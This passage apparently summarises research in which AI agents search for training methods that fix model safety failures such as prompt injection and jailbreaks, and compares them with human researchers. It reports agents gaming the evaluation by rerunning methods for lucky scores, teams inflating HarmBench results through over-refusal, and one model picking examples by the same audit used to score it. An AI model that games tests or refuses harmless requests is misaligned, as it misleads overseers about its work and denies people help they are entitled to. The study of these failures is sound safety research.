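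The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. The comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents typically tested about 150 methods. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as best came from the cheating attempts.

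In extra experiments where the agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement there. On two others, it achieved 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative score meaning that it made the model worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no average gain on the tests they hadn't seen. These experiments are closer to attacker-defender training than Kutasov and colleagues' experiment is, and they suggest the same danger.

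The single-benchmark teams also found that refusing more was an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, methods that the evaluator rejected for over-refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, it had a set of roughly 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human preference comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Sonnet 5's set achieved 65% of the possible improvement in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had been choosing its examples by their results in that same audit, so they would probably do less well in a new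 one.

The project doesn't show how joint training compares with the methods the agents found, because the agents rarely had time for reinforcement learning in a 30-minute run. The agents also need a benchmark or an audit to check whether a method has worked, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.
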